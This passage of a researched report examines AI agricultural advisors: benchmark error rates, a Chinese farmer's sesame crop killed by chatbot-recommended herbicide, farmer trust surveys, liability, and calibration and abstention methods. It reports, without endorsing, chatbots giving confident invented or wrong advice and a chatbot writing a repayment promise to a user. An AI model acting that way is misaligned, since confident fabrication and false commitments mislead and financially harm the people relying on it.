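Smaller models are often wrong even about whether a leaf is diseased. In *Hallucination Behavior in Multimodal LLMs Across Agricultural Image Interpretation and Generation Tasks*, Ghose, Bashir and colleagues (2026) asked several freely available models whether tomato leaves were healthy or diseased. The models were right 63% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Giving them one example photo of each kind raised the best result to 86.8%. They sometimes missed disease and sometimes reported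 it in healthy leaves. A missed disease may lead a farmer to treat the crop too late, and a false alarm may lead her to buy a spray she doesn't need.

### Where mistakes cluster, and which ones do harm

Farming models seem to do worst on less common subjects. In the Bihar test, Singh and colleagues combined recall and precision into one score for the fine-tuned GPT-4o Mini. It averaged 58.5% for maize and 47.1% for vegetables. Among the topics, it did best on irrigation (61.1%) and worst on harvest timing (44.6%), and it scored only 22.7% on when to harvest vegetables. The team suggests that their training data had few vegetables, and that the right harvest date depends on the variety, the weather and the market. The test had only 211 questions for 19 combinations of crop and topic, about 11 each, so the order of the topics is uncertain.

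The pattern is similar for rare plant diseases. In *AgriChain*, Mahmood, Yu and Anwer (2026) fine-tuned a small model that identified the disease in 73.1% of 1,000 leaf photos, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model scored 0.66 out of 1 when common diseases counted for more, but only 0.47 when every disease counted equally, so it was much weaker on diseases with few photos. A farmer with an unusual crop or disease may also have more trouble finding a neighbour who knows the answer.

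Errors about local product approvals are the least well measured. Singh and colleagues report that pesticide rules differ between places such as Bihar and western Kenya, and that approvals and pest resistance can change within one to three years. They excluded answers that recommended banned pesticides, but didn't publish a count. The Bangladeshi check doesn't measure these errors either, because it compares an answer with a particular publication. If a pesticide lost its approval after the publication came out, a model that still recommended it would be scored as correct.

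Some of these errors are incomplete answers and others are harmful ones. "Use imidacloprid against the pests" is incomplete because it leaves out the dose, but the farmer may find that elsewhere, perhaps on the label, and end up doing the right thing. "Use 5 ml per litre" is harmful if the right amount is 0.5 ml, because the farmer has no reason to look further. By this standard, most of the shortfall in the Bangladeshi and Bihar tests came from incomplete answers. Invented chemicals and wrong doses were much rarer, but a single one can do more harm than dozens of vague answers.

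Incomplete advice can be dangerous. If it doesn't mention that the farmer should wear gloves or wait two weeks between spraying and picking, she can follow every instruction and still poison herself or her customers. Neither test shows how many of the missing facts concerned safety. Models in the Bangladeshi test also rarely declined to answer or asked for a missing detail when they should have, so a vague question could get a confident recommendation.

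### Older models and newer ones

Most of the tested models are far behind the leading ones of late 2026. The Bihar test used GPT-4o and others mostly from 2024, and the strongest commercial model in the Bangladeshi test was a version of Gemini 2.5. Among newer tests, *AgroTools* (2026) includes GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and *AgriGym* (2026) examines how models use evidence and outside tools in farming consultations. But none of the chemical and dose checks described here includes a leading late-2026 model, so we don't know how often those models invent doses in Bengali or Hindi.

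Newer models will probably recall more facts and read tables better. In *AgriEval* (2025), a Chinese-language test, researchers examined 200 of GPT-4o Mini's mistakes. Most came from missing knowledge of farming, and only 8% from misunderstanding the question. But even a better model may give a bad answer if the speech software turns the word "fertiliser" into "food", or if the only available guidance is ten years old.

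Farmers also won't necessarily get the best model. Services that answer millions of questions have to keep costs down, and Singh and colleagues recommend small fine-tuned models partly because theirs cost about 15% as much as GPT-4 to run. The results for small models may therefore stay relevant for some time. Reza and colleagues have published their questions, so a service could run the chemical check on its own model before offering it to farmers.

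## Can a farmer catch a wrong answer, and who pays for it?

On 10 July 2026 a 67-year-old farmer named Wu, from Chuzhou in eastern China, asked a chatbot how to get rid of the weeds and insects in his sesame, saying he wanted to spray by drone. The chatbot recommended four chemicals, which Wu mixed and sprayed over the whole field, about 10 hectares. By the next day the sesame was dying faster than the weeds. Asia Business Daily's *Sesame Died Before the Weeds* puts the loss at around 150,000 yuan, or more than $20,000.

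Some English reports got the chemicals wrong because they relied on machine translation. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese farmer kills 25 acres of crops*, for example, blamed "flusulfasulfaether", which doesn't exist. The Chinese names appear in a Litchi News report reprinted by 凤凰网安徽, the Anhui edition of the Phoenix news site, as *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026). The four chemicals were two herbicides, haloxyfop-P-methyl and fomesafen, and two insecticides, thiamethoxam and emamectin benzoate. Haloxyfop kills grasses and generally spares broadleaf crops, so it was a reasonable choice. Fomesafen, which kills broadleaf weeds in soybean fields, was enough to kill the sesame because sesame is also a broadleaf plant.

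Wu's farm is at least five times the size of a typical smallholding. On one acre, the same mistake would have cost about 6,000 yuan, though that could be a larger share of a poor family's income. He was using a general chatbot, not a farming service. 百姓关注's *农户照搬AI方案致百亩芝麻一夜枯萎* (2026), a Chinese news post, identifies it as ByteDance's Doubao, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1654* lists the product as unconfirmed. Customer service staff told reporters that the software had no knowledge base of its own and put its answers together from public web pages.

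### How trust replaced checking

Wu doubted the chatbot when he started using it a little over a year earlier. Its answers about fertiliser and when to spray proved useful, and eventually he followed them without checking.

That mistake was understandable, but a long run of good answers is weak evidence that a rare disaster won't happen. Suppose one answer in 100 would destroy a crop. A farmer who asks 100 questions has a 37% chance of never getting such an answer, and could reasonably conclude that the advisor is safe. The good answers may also have been to easier questions. For example, an advisor can be reliable on when to spread urea but not on which herbicides are safe to spray over sesame.

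Farmers also judge advice by how well it fits what they already know. In early user tests of FarmerChat in India and Kenya, according to Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services*, trust rose when advice matched farmers' experience and when it had repeatedly worked for them. Farm staff in Pakistan trusted *Kissan-Dost* (2026), a WhatsApp chatbot connected to soil sensors, partly because its advice seemed precise and specific to their fields.

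Farmers can sensibly test an answer against their own experience, but only on familiar subjects. Precision is a poorer test, since a hallucinated dose can be just as exact as a correct one.

A natural-sounding answer can mislead in the same way. *Generative AI-powered voice technology in agricultural advisory services*, by Babu and Ramadugo, describes a Telugu voice agent made by the Indian startup Farm Vaidya, which Ramadugo runs. Farmers told the company that even correct answers felt unnatural, so it trained its models on recorded conversations between scientists and farmers. Early versions also gave some wrong doses, which the company dealt with separately. The training makes the agent easier to use, but it would also make a wrong dose sound as natural as a right one.

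Farmers have better reason to trust an answer that a qualified person has checked. *Pezego-HITL* (2026) describes a Ghanaian system in which extension officers verify the AI's drafts. The 36 farmers surveyed strongly agreed that knowing this increased their trust. The sample is small, but their trust was at least based on something that makes errors less likely.

### Why most wrong answers are hard to spot

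The damage from Wu's mistake was visible overnight, so if he had sprayed a strip at the edge of the field and waited a day, he would have lost a few plants instead of the crop. Most bad advice takes longer to do visible damage. A farmer who plants on the wrong date or uses too little fertiliser finds out weeks later or at harvest, and by then a dry spell or an insect attack could also explain the poor crop. Bold and colleagues' model of diluted fertiliser, described earlier, suggests that several seasons of experience may not be enough to tell these causes apart.

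Even specialists have trouble with this. 蔣永正, a researcher at Taiwan's government pesticide institute, wrote in a farming magazine that crop damage from pesticides is hard to diagnose because most cases are isolated and involve many uncertain factors. Farmers there often mixed several products in one spray, as Wu did.

Checking before acting is better, and the simplest check is to read the label. Wu didn't compare the plan with the crops listed on the fomesafen label, according to 本地新探's *安徽67岁农户吴大伯听AI洒农药，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎，损失究竟谁承担？* (2026), a self-published column. But a label only helps a farmer who can read it, and one who buys a small amount from an opened container may never see it.

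Wu could also have asked the chatbot again beforehand, this time about whether any of the four products could harm sesame. It might have warned him about fomesafen, which it correctly identified when he asked afterwards what had gone wrong. But that later question included a strong hint, since the crop had already died.

A farmer can get a second opinion from a neighbour or a shopkeeper. In 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025), one Kenyan FarmerChat user said he confirms recommendations with the agrovet, a shop that sells farm chemicals and animal medicines. The shopkeeper knows the products but also profits from selling them. Davis, Jones-Garcia and Singaraju, in *Grounding AI in practice*, point to farmers' WhatsApp groups, where members discuss advice together before anyone relies on it. A farmer who gets an instant private answer can easily skip that discussion, and another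 FarmerChat user in Kenya said happily, "I don't go asking people for farming advice."

### What farmers notice and what they do

The 60 Decibels survey, done with Digital Green, is the most detailed study of how farmers treat an AI advisor's answers. Interviewers phoned 450 randomly chosen Kenyan users of FarmerChat in July and August 2025. Of the 421 who rated its recommendations, 82% called them "very trustworthy" and nearly all the others "somewhat trustworthy".

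The survey then tested whether farmers acted on particular answers. Interviewers, who did not know what FarmerChat had advised, reminded farmers of questions they had recently asked it and recorded what they had done. About two thirds had taken some action. Among those whose actions 60 Decibels could compare with the advice, 39% had followed it completely, 41% had followed it partly and 20% had done something else. Some of the farmers who did not follow it completely may have spotted a problem and adapted the advice. Others may have misremembered it or been unable to get what it called for.

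Farmers did notice some faults. Only 27 people said an answer was incomplete, and their reasons included missing information, generic advice, a reply to the wrong question and a failure to consider local conditions. One woman sent a photo of a diseased avocado and learned that the app didn't cover avocados. Farmers can notice such problems without knowing agronomy, because they know what they asked, what grows on their land and what the local shop sells. An invented dose of a real pesticide is harder to notice, because they would already need to know the correct dose.

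Only eight of the 450 farmers surveyed mentioned inaccurate information as a problem. Either FarmerChat was rarely wrong or its users rarely noticed, and the survey can't show which. 60 Decibels had the text of the answers but compared it with what farmers did, not with what an agronomist would have advised. Farmers may have missed errors, because 61% said that all or most of the information was new to them, so they couldn't have compared it with their own experience.

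Wrong answers can also spread. In the survey, 79% of users had passed on FarmerChat's advice in the previous 30 days, and about a third of them had shared it with more than ten people. A farmer who asks a neighbour for a second opinion may therefore hear the same FarmerChat advice repeated.

These users are not typical smallholders, since about half had a university or similar education and all had chosen to use the app. The 800 users of the AIEP services were also better educated than average, yet Collis and colleagues report that a third of them found some of the information hard to understand, and those with less schooling had more trouble.

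Other Kenyan farmers were much more sceptical. Ng'ang'a, Grossi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Farmer Information Ecosystems in Kenya*, asked 120 farmers in four counties to assess AI-written advice in group discussions. The farmers found it clear, scoring it 1.58 out of 2, but complained that it lacked local examples. Many doubted its source and preferred extension officers or local radio. One likely reason for the difference is that the FarmerChat users had already had good experiences with the advice, while people who distrusted the app would not have used it.

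Neither kind of study shows whether the trust is deserved. Most FarmerChat users said their last season had been much better because of the advice, but they had no comparable season without it. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (2025), a trial of the app's effect on Kenyan farmers' knowledge, harvests and incomes, runs until March 2027.

### Who bears the loss

Wu contacted the chatbot's customer service, whose staff said they would register his loss and pass it on. According to 本地新探, neither the company nor the shop that sold him the chemicals offered compensation, and the shop argued that it had only supplied what he asked for. The column also includes a claim, marked as unverified, that no farmer in China has yet won damages for bad AI advice.

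The company's main defence is likely to be its warning, a small line at the top of the chat that told users AI content may be wrong and that they should check it. Wu had never noticed it. He said one sentence of caution in the plan itself would have stopped him.

Doubao's user agreement goes beyond a warning and makes users responsible for the consequences of decisions they base on its answers, according to 财通社's *4亿人都在用的豆包，今天成了全网最大的笑话* (2026), a Chinese news article about two lawsuits against the company that runs it. One user, surnamed Li, lost 600 yuan because Doubao told him that cancelling a flight would cost 5% of the fare, when the real charge was 40%. The chatbot then wrote him a letter promising to repay the money, and he eventually sued. The other, surnamed Shi, blamed Doubao for recommending an unlucky date for his mother's burial. He argued in court that the agreement unfairly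 puts the burden on users and that a general warning is not enough. The company denied any fault.

That argument matters to farmers, even though the burial claim is weak. Under China's Civil Code, a company that writes standard terms must take reasonable steps to draw attention to any clause that limits its liability, and a clause that unreasonably shifts liability to the customer is void. Wu could argue that a line of small print doesn't draw enough attention to the clause. He would normally still have to prove that the company was at fault, and a court could reduce his damages if he was careless. China's pesticide regulations require farmers to follow the label. They also require dealers to ask buyers about their pest problem and explain what a product is for, so Wu may have a clearer claim against the shop than against the chatbot's owner.

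India's Consumer Protection Act of 2019 gives customers a relatively cheap way to claim for poor service, but it excludes free services, and most AI advisors for smallholders are free. A farmer could still sue for negligence in an ordinary court, but that is slower, and she would have to prove that the provider owed her a duty of care. She is much better protected if she buys bad seed. In 2012 India's Supreme Court upheld compensation under the earlier version of the Act for farmers who had bought defective seed from a state-owned company.

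Any claim also needs evidence. Wu's evidence was unusually good, with a saved conversation, a crop that died overnight and technicians who identified the chemical. Even so, 本地新探 warns that the formal damage assessment a court would want is slow and expensive. For a family that lost part of one acre of maize after planting on the wrong date, the assessment could cost more than the loss and might not separate the effect of the advice from that of the weather.

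Crop insurance probably won't help either. India's national scheme, Pradhan Mantri Fasal Bima Yojana, mainly pays when the average yield across an area, such as a village council's, falls below a threshold. If one farmer sprays the wrong herbicide, the average barely changes. The scheme also excludes losses from preventable risks, and an insurer could easily argue that using the wrong chemical was preventable.

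## Can the AI advisor tell when it is likely to be wrong?

Farmers can seldom spot a wrong dose themselves, so any warning has to come from the advisor. To warn them only about doubtful answers, the advisor needs some sign of which answers those are.

### What calibration means

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 answers it gives with 90% confidence, about 90 should be correct. If only 75 are, the model is overconfident.

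Researchers often sum this up as the expected calibration error. They sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose an advisor gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 75 right, then gives another 100 at 60% confidence and gets 55 right. The gaps are 15 and 5 points, so the calibration error is 10 points.

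A useful confidence signal has to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as have a low calibration error. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an advisor that is right 70% of the time and attaches 70% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. The usual measure of how well a signal separates them is the AUROC, the chance that it marks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. The AUROC is 0.5 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect signal.

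### The model's own estimate

The easiest way to get a signal is to ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 1 along with its answer. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11 models on six sets of questions in English. The models' average confidence was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time.

The models were most overconfident on hard questions. In one test, they guessed the age at which a person would die, given only the person's sex and current age, and estimated the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. When the guess had to be within one year, their average confidence was 34%, but the true chance, based on life tables, was under 10%. On easy science and reading questions, most models were underconfident. The models were also overconfident when judging whether a given answer was true,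 which is roughly what an advisor does if it checks its own draft.

Models that reason at length before answering had an average calibration error of 4 points on the lifespan test, compared with 15 for ordinary chat models. But reasoning is slower and costs more, which is a drawback for a telephone service.

Results were more encouraging in *Alvorada-Bench* (2025), a test based on Brazilian university entrance exams. Answers that models marked as nearly certain were right more than 90% of the time, and accuracy fell steadily as the stated uncertainty rose. Both findings can hold, because a model's more confident answers can be right more often even if its stated confidence is too high on difficult material. Exam questions cover subjects that millions of web pages explain, but a question about a minor vegetable in one district is probably one of the difficult ones, where stated confidence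 is least reliable.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times, since a language model's wording and content vary from one attempt to the next. If it has little to go on, its answers tend to scatter. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a score. They generate about ten answers and use software to group those that mean the same thing, which it decides by checking whether each answer implies the other. Then they calculate how spread out the groups are:

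entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …),

where each p is the share of answers in one group.

For example, the official advice on the Bangladeshi question about rice blast was 2 grams of mancozeb per litre. If seven of ten answers recommend that, two recommend carbendazim and one recommends something else, the entropy is 0.80. It is 0 if all ten agree and 2.30 if all ten differ.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true. But the software can group answers badly. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, it treated a full date and the year alone as different answers, so a correct answer looked doubtful. Farming advice would have the same problem if one answer gave a dose and another gave the dose plus a date for the second spray. For longer replies, Farquhar and colleagues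 split the text into single facts and test each one, which multiplies the computation again.

Checking whether a model's answers agree also helps catch errors in stronger models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in 2026, describes a test on 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered every question twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent, and the system withheld the answer if they were not. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to 14%, while its right answers fell only from 49% to 42%. For Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9% and right ones from 71% to 61%. About a quarter of the answers that GPT-5 still gave were wrong.

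Some of these errors remain because asking the same question repeatedly can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time. Entropy measures only how much the answers differ, so it is zero whether all ten recommend the right fungicide or the same wrong one. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't help in such cases.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured the effect by asking four small models trivia and science questions. They counted an error as consistent if 15 further attempts all gave the same wrong answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 for errors that varied, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 for consistent errors, often worse than chance (0.5). Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many consistent ones. As models improve, the mistakes that remain may be harder to catch with semantic entropy.

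Tan and colleagues trained a detector on the internal activity of both the answering model and a second model, and it caught more consistent errors than one trained on the answering model alone. On the questions where one Qwen model made a consistent error, a larger Llama model consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. A second model would help less if both had learned the same outdated spraying advice from the same web pages, which is more likely for farming than for trivia.

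Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that most confidence scores for language models measure whether answers are consistent, not whether they are true. They also compared three scores on one model and found that they flagged very different questions. Of the 10% of questions that one score marked as most doubtful, another marked only 15% to 37%. They are right that these scores miss consistent errors, but a check that removes two thirds of GPT-5's wrong answers is useful even if it never looks anything up. Agreement scores shouldn't be read as probabilities, though, since eight matching answers out of ten don't mean an 80% chance of being right. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Question Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* found that common versions of these scores are systematically miscalibrated.

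### Signals from documents and photos

An advisor that uses retrieval can also score how closely each passage matches the question by comparing the numbers that represent them. Low scores across the collection suggest that it has nothing on the subject. Missing topics cause many bad answers. In a test of *KrishokBondhu* (2025), a voice advisor for Bengali farmers, 18.2% of the answers were poor, mostly because the collection had little on the topic or lacked recent developments. The test may have been tiny, since the published percentages match two poor answers out of 11.

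A high score is weaker evidence, because a passage can be on a similar subject without applying to the farm. Reza and colleagues note that words for symptoms are rarely specific to one crop, which is partly why searches return passages about the wrong one. For example, "yellow spots on the leaves" matches passages about both beans and groundnuts.

Conflicts between sources are another sign that the advisor may be wrong. Software can compare the doses in the retrieved passages, or compare a farmer's words with her photo. In KrishokTech, built by Reza and colleagues, the farmer has to confirm the crop if she writes about potato but her photo shows a rice leaf. The system also removes a dose from its answer if neither the retrieved passages nor the ranges set by two national research institutes support it. This check can catch an error that the model makes consistently, because it compares the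 answer with sources outside the model.

Checking whether sources agree fails when they share an error, for example because several leaflets copied one outdated table. Sources can also disagree when none of them is wrong. One fertiliser rate may be right for sandy soil and another for clay, in which case the conflict means only that the advisor needs to know the soil type.

A photo classifier is a program trained to sort pictures into a fixed list of diseases. It gives each disease a raw score, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. Suppose the raw scores for three maize diseases are 4, 1 and 0. Softmax gives the first disease 94%. If the photo instead shows a disease that isn't on the list, the raw scores might be −1, −4 and −5, because the leaf doesn't look much like any of the three. The first disease still gets 94%, because softmax uses only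 the differences between the scores.

*Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model* (2026) tested how well a program that identifies crops from satellite images works in new regions and seasons. It notes that, in general, one model's softmax score can't show whether an image is unlike those the model trained on. The researchers therefore ran the model repeatedly with random parts switched off and measured how much the results varied. Even this gave only a minimum estimate of the uncertainty.

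Language models that assess photos can have a different bias, towards overstating risk. *Fusing Perceptual Vision Experts with Multimodal LLMs for Explainable Plant Disease Diagnosis* (2026) compared how often two models labelled a plant's condition a severe risk with how common the most dangerous disease was in the photo collection, and found that one of them, Qwen, used that label too often. Developers can correct this bias with a simple adjustment fitted to photos with known diagnoses. But disease is usually much more common in a photo collection than in a field, so they would need field data to get the adjustment right.

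None of these signals would detect a speech recognition error such as "mosquitoes" for "mushroom", because ten answers about mosquitoes can agree with each other and closely match the retrieved passages. Detecting this kind of error requires a signal from the speech recognition software.

### Choosing a cut-off

To act on a signal, a service has to pick a cut-off and hold back any answer more doubtful than that. A strict cut-off prevents more errors but leaves more questions unanswered. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) describes a way to set the cut-off so that the error rate stays under a chosen limit. The table shows the paper's results for Llama 3.1 8B, one of the small models in the Bangladeshi test, on multiple-choice questions that need everyday common sense, with semantic entropy as the doubt signal.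 The last two columns are calculated from the paper's averages.

| Chosen error limit | Questions answered | Errors among the answers | Right answers per 100 questions | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39.1% | 4.1% | 37.5 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 60.8% | 9.0% | 55.3 | 5.5 |
| 15% | 77.0% | 14.0% | 66.2 | 10.8 |
| 20% | 87.4% | 19.0% | 70.8 | 16.6 |
| 25% | 95.5% | 23.8% | 72.8 | 22.7 |
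| No limit | 100% | 27.1% | 72.9 | 27.1 |

A 20% limit avoids about ten wrong answers per 100 questions while withholding only two right ones. The strictest limit avoids nearly all the errors but also withholds half of the model's right answers. A better model or a better signal would improve this trade-off.

To set the cut-off, the service runs the model on questions with known answers and records how doubtful each answer looks and whether it is right. For each possible cut-off, it counts the errors among the answers that would have been sent. Because a small sample can look good by luck, it also works out how high the true error rate could plausibly be. It then picks the cut-off that lets the most answers through while keeping that higher figure under the limit.

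Suppose the limit on wrong answers is 10% and the service wants to be 95% sure of keeping to it. If 200 test answers pass a cut-off and 12 of them are wrong, the observed error rate is 6% and the true rate could be as high as about 9.6%, so the cut-off is acceptable. If 14 are wrong, the observed rate is 7% but the true rate could be as high as about 10.7%, so the service has to choose a stricter cut-off. Lower limits require more checked answers. Even if every answer is right, it takes 59 to support a 5% limit and 299 to support a 1% limit.

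Sometimes no cut-off works. For Vicuna 7B, an older model that got 41% of the questions wrong, the procedure never found one in 100 attempts that met a 5% limit. A developer can use this result to recognize that the model isn't good enough for the job.

The 5% limit applies to the average over all questions, so the advisor can meet it and still often be wrong about one crop. If 90 of every 100 answers are about maize and 10 are about vegetables, and 3% of the maize answers and 20% of the vegetable answers are wrong, the overall error rate is 4.7%. A service could set a separate cut-off for each crop, but it would need enough checked answers for each one.

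### When the questions change

The guarantee holds only if new questions and test questions are like random draws from the same pool. This is often untrue in farming. The fall armyworm, a caterpillar from the Americas that eats maize, reached West Africa in 2016. An advisor tested on questions from earlier years would have had no examples of it, and might have mistaken it for a familiar stem borer in every report. If so, its ten answers would agree, and the wrong advice would pass the cut-off.

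A new district may have different soils, crop names and approved pesticides. In a drought year, farmers ask about replanting and feeding animals, topics that may have hardly come up in the wetter season when the service chose its test questions. Dong and Shinnou's guarantee also holds only if the model stays the same, so the cut-off may no longer be valid after a supplier updates the model.

Some signals of error stay more reliable than others when the questions change. Farquhar and colleagues compared semantic entropy with a detector trained on examples of right and wrong answers, and the detector got worse when those examples came from a different set of questions. Semantic entropy needs no such examples, but setting its cut-off does. A service therefore has to keep checking a sample of recent answers and reset the cut-off when the error rate drifts. It will usually discover a new pest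 only after some farmers have asked about it.

### Why models tend to guess

Part of the overconfidence comes from how developers train and test models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that some errors are unavoidable when a model learns from text, even if the text contains no mistakes. Facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays, can't be worked out from other facts. They calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. A fertiliser rate for a minor crop may likewise appear in only one district bulletin. The comparison is loose, because rates for similar crops are often similar, which gives the model a clue it lacks for birthdays.

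Later training could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know the answer, but Kalai and colleagues say the tests used to evaluate models discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model can only gain by guessing. The *Nature* paper examined ten influential tests and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave little.

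The paper's comparison of two OpenAI models shows how misleading such scores can be. On the factual questions, o4-mini was right 20.6% of the time and GPT-5-mini 16.0%, so o4-mini ranks first on accuracy. But GPT-5-mini would be much safer for a farmer. It declined to answer most of the questions and so gave wrong answers to only 20.8%, while o4-mini gave wrong answers to 76.8%.

People who rate answers during training add to the problem because they often prefer a fluent, confident reply to a hedged one, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), and the model learns to produce what they prefer. Farming models can also learn this from their own training material. Reza and colleagues found that their model declined unsafe requests less often after further training on their Bengali questions.

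The remedy in the *Nature* paper is to take off points for errors and tell the model the penalty in advance. If a wrong answer loses L points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L), which is 75% for a penalty of three points and 90% for nine. Four leading models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, declined more often when the stated penalty was higher. But with penalties of three and nine points all of them scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by never answering. The test dates from February 2026, and newer models may be better, but telling these models to answer only when 90% sure clearly didn't make them 90% reliable.

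Farming tests can reward guessing too. Digital Green's method counts how many of an expert's facts appear in the advisor's answer, so an advisor that declines a question scores zero on recall and could do better by guessing. KrishokChat is a partial exception, since it includes about 20,000 questions for which the right response is to decline or to ask for a missing detail.

### Has anyone measured this on farmers' questions?

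Apparently nobody has published a test of how well calibrated models are on questions that smallholders actually asked. The tests that used questions from Bangladeshi farmers and from FarmerChat scored the content of the answers, not the models' confidence. Kpodo and colleagues say that tests of farming advisors should measure how models handle uncertainty, and that agreeing on standard measures is still a challenge. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning General-Purpose Large Language Models for Agricultural Applications*, propose that experts rate from 1 to 5 how well an answer states its limits. They haven't yet tested a model this way. Such a rating would also judge the wording, so a wrong answer could earn full marks for careful phrasing.

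The language gap is just as large. Michael and colleagues used English questions, and the Brazilian exams are in Portuguese, which is well represented online. For Bengali, Swahili or Gikuyu there is only indirect evidence, and it is discouraging. Models are most overconfident where they are least accurate, and they answer farming questions in Bengali poorly. Agreement scores may also be less reliable in these languages, because the software that judges whether two answers mean the same thing must work well enough in the language to detect a changed dose.

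A service could fill much of this gap itself with a few hundred real questions, the advisor's answers with a confidence score for each, and an agronomist to mark the answers right or wrong without seeing the scores. Of 50 answers given with 90% confidence, a well-calibrated advisor should get between about 41 and 49 right. A sample of this size would be enough to detect an advisor that is right only 70% of the time, but not one that is right 85% of the time. The 350 questions from farmers that Reza and colleagues used for testing would be enough for a first attempt in Bengali.

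## When should the AI advisor answer, ask a question or decline?

Even a well-calibrated advisor has to decide how confident it must be before answering. That depends on what the farmer gains if the advice is right and what she loses if it is wrong. A confidence of 80% is plenty for advice on when to weed, but far too little for recommending a spray that could kill the crop.

### How confident does the advisor need to be?

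Suppose a farmer asks what to spray on potatoes with yellow spots on their leaves. In this invented example, the right spray would save $40 of her crop and the wrong one would destroy $400 of it. If the advisor declines, she doesn't spray, and we can count that as zero. Call the gain B, the loss L and the chance that the advice is right p. The average result of answering is

pB − (1 − p)L.

Answering beats declining when this is above zero, which means

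p > L/(L + B).

Here the break-even probability is 400/440, or about 91%. It would be 50% if the gain and the loss were equal. The same rule sets the break-even point in a test that penalizes wrong answers, with points in place of money.

Declining can also lose the farmer money, because she may then guess or buy whatever the shopkeeper recommends. If those alternatives lose her $100 on average, the advisor only has to do better than that, and the threshold falls to (400 − 100)/440, or about 68%. An advisor should therefore answer more readily where farmers' other sources of advice are worse.

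Poverty, by contrast, raises the threshold. If losing $400 is as bad for a poor family as losing $800 would be for a richer one, the threshold becomes 800/840, or 95%.

The rule also works only if the advisor's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the advisor reports 95% confidence on questions like this one but is right 85% of the time, it will clear the 91% threshold and answer, and the farmers who follow its advice will lose an average of $26 each.

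### Can a model apply the rule itself?

The simplest approach is to tell the model what is at stake and let it decide. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, tried this with six models from 2024. They gave the models multiple-choice exam questions and told them the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and declining. In one version a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one cost a point, so answering could never help. The models still declined only 6% to 42% of a set of hard science questions.

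The models could do the arithmetic. When the researchers offered the same payoffs as a plain gamble, with no exam question, the models declined 93% to 99% of the time. They did badly when they had to answer a question, judge their own confidence and weigh the payoffs all at once.

Making these three separate requests helped when the penalty for errors was high. When a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost eight, answering was worthwhile only above 89% confidence. Under that scoring, the separate requests raised the average score on medical exam questions from −0.57 to −0.16, still below the zero that declining every question would have scored. When the penalty was low enough that even a random guess would gain points on average, the separate requests lowered the score slightly, from 0.77 to 0.74.

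Another approach is to train the model to follow a stated threshold, such as "answer only if you are at least 90% sure". Kalai and colleagues proposed putting such thresholds in the instructions. An early attempt at this training failed. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026), the training procedure rescaled the rewards within each group of answers to a question, so in most groups a large penalty for errors had the same effect as a small one. He, He and colleagues removed the rescaling and also reduced the most extreme penalties to keep the training stable.

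Their small model then did respond to the threshold. As the threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the model went from declining about 19% of questions to about 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 68% to 81%, still well short of 90%. If the potato advice were right 81% of the time, it would lose the farmer $44 on average. The tests covered mathematics, general knowledge and science, so accuracy on farming questions could be even lower.

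For now, a service would do better to have ordinary software compare a tested confidence score with the threshold. Software can store a separate threshold for each kind of question and apply it every time.

### What is a clarifying question worth?

Now suppose the farmer didn't say which crop has the yellow spots, and the advisor is 80% sure she means potatoes. If it recommends the potato spray, the average result is

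0.8 × $40 − 0.2 × $400 = −$48.

Declining is better, because the farmer then neither gains nor loses money. But the advisor could ask which crop it is. If she says potatoes, it recommends the spray and she gains $40. If she names a crop it knows nothing about, it declines and she loses nothing. With an 80% chance that the crop is potatoes, asking gains her an average of 0.8 × $40 = $32, minus the cost of asking. If the advisor also knows the right spray for the other crop, and it saves her as much, the average gain is $40, minus the same cost.

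A question is worth even more when the farmer's alternatives are bad. If declining would cost her $100, the advisor's best choice without asking is to answer, which loses her $48 on average. If it asks first, her average result is 0.8 × $40 − 0.2 × $100 = $12, an improvement of $60.

The main drawback of asking a question is that it takes the farmer's time and patience. On a phone call, each extra exchange adds several seconds of waiting, and some callers will hang up. A question also doesn't help if the farmer can't answer it. She knows which crop she planted, but probably not whether the spots on it are early or late blight.

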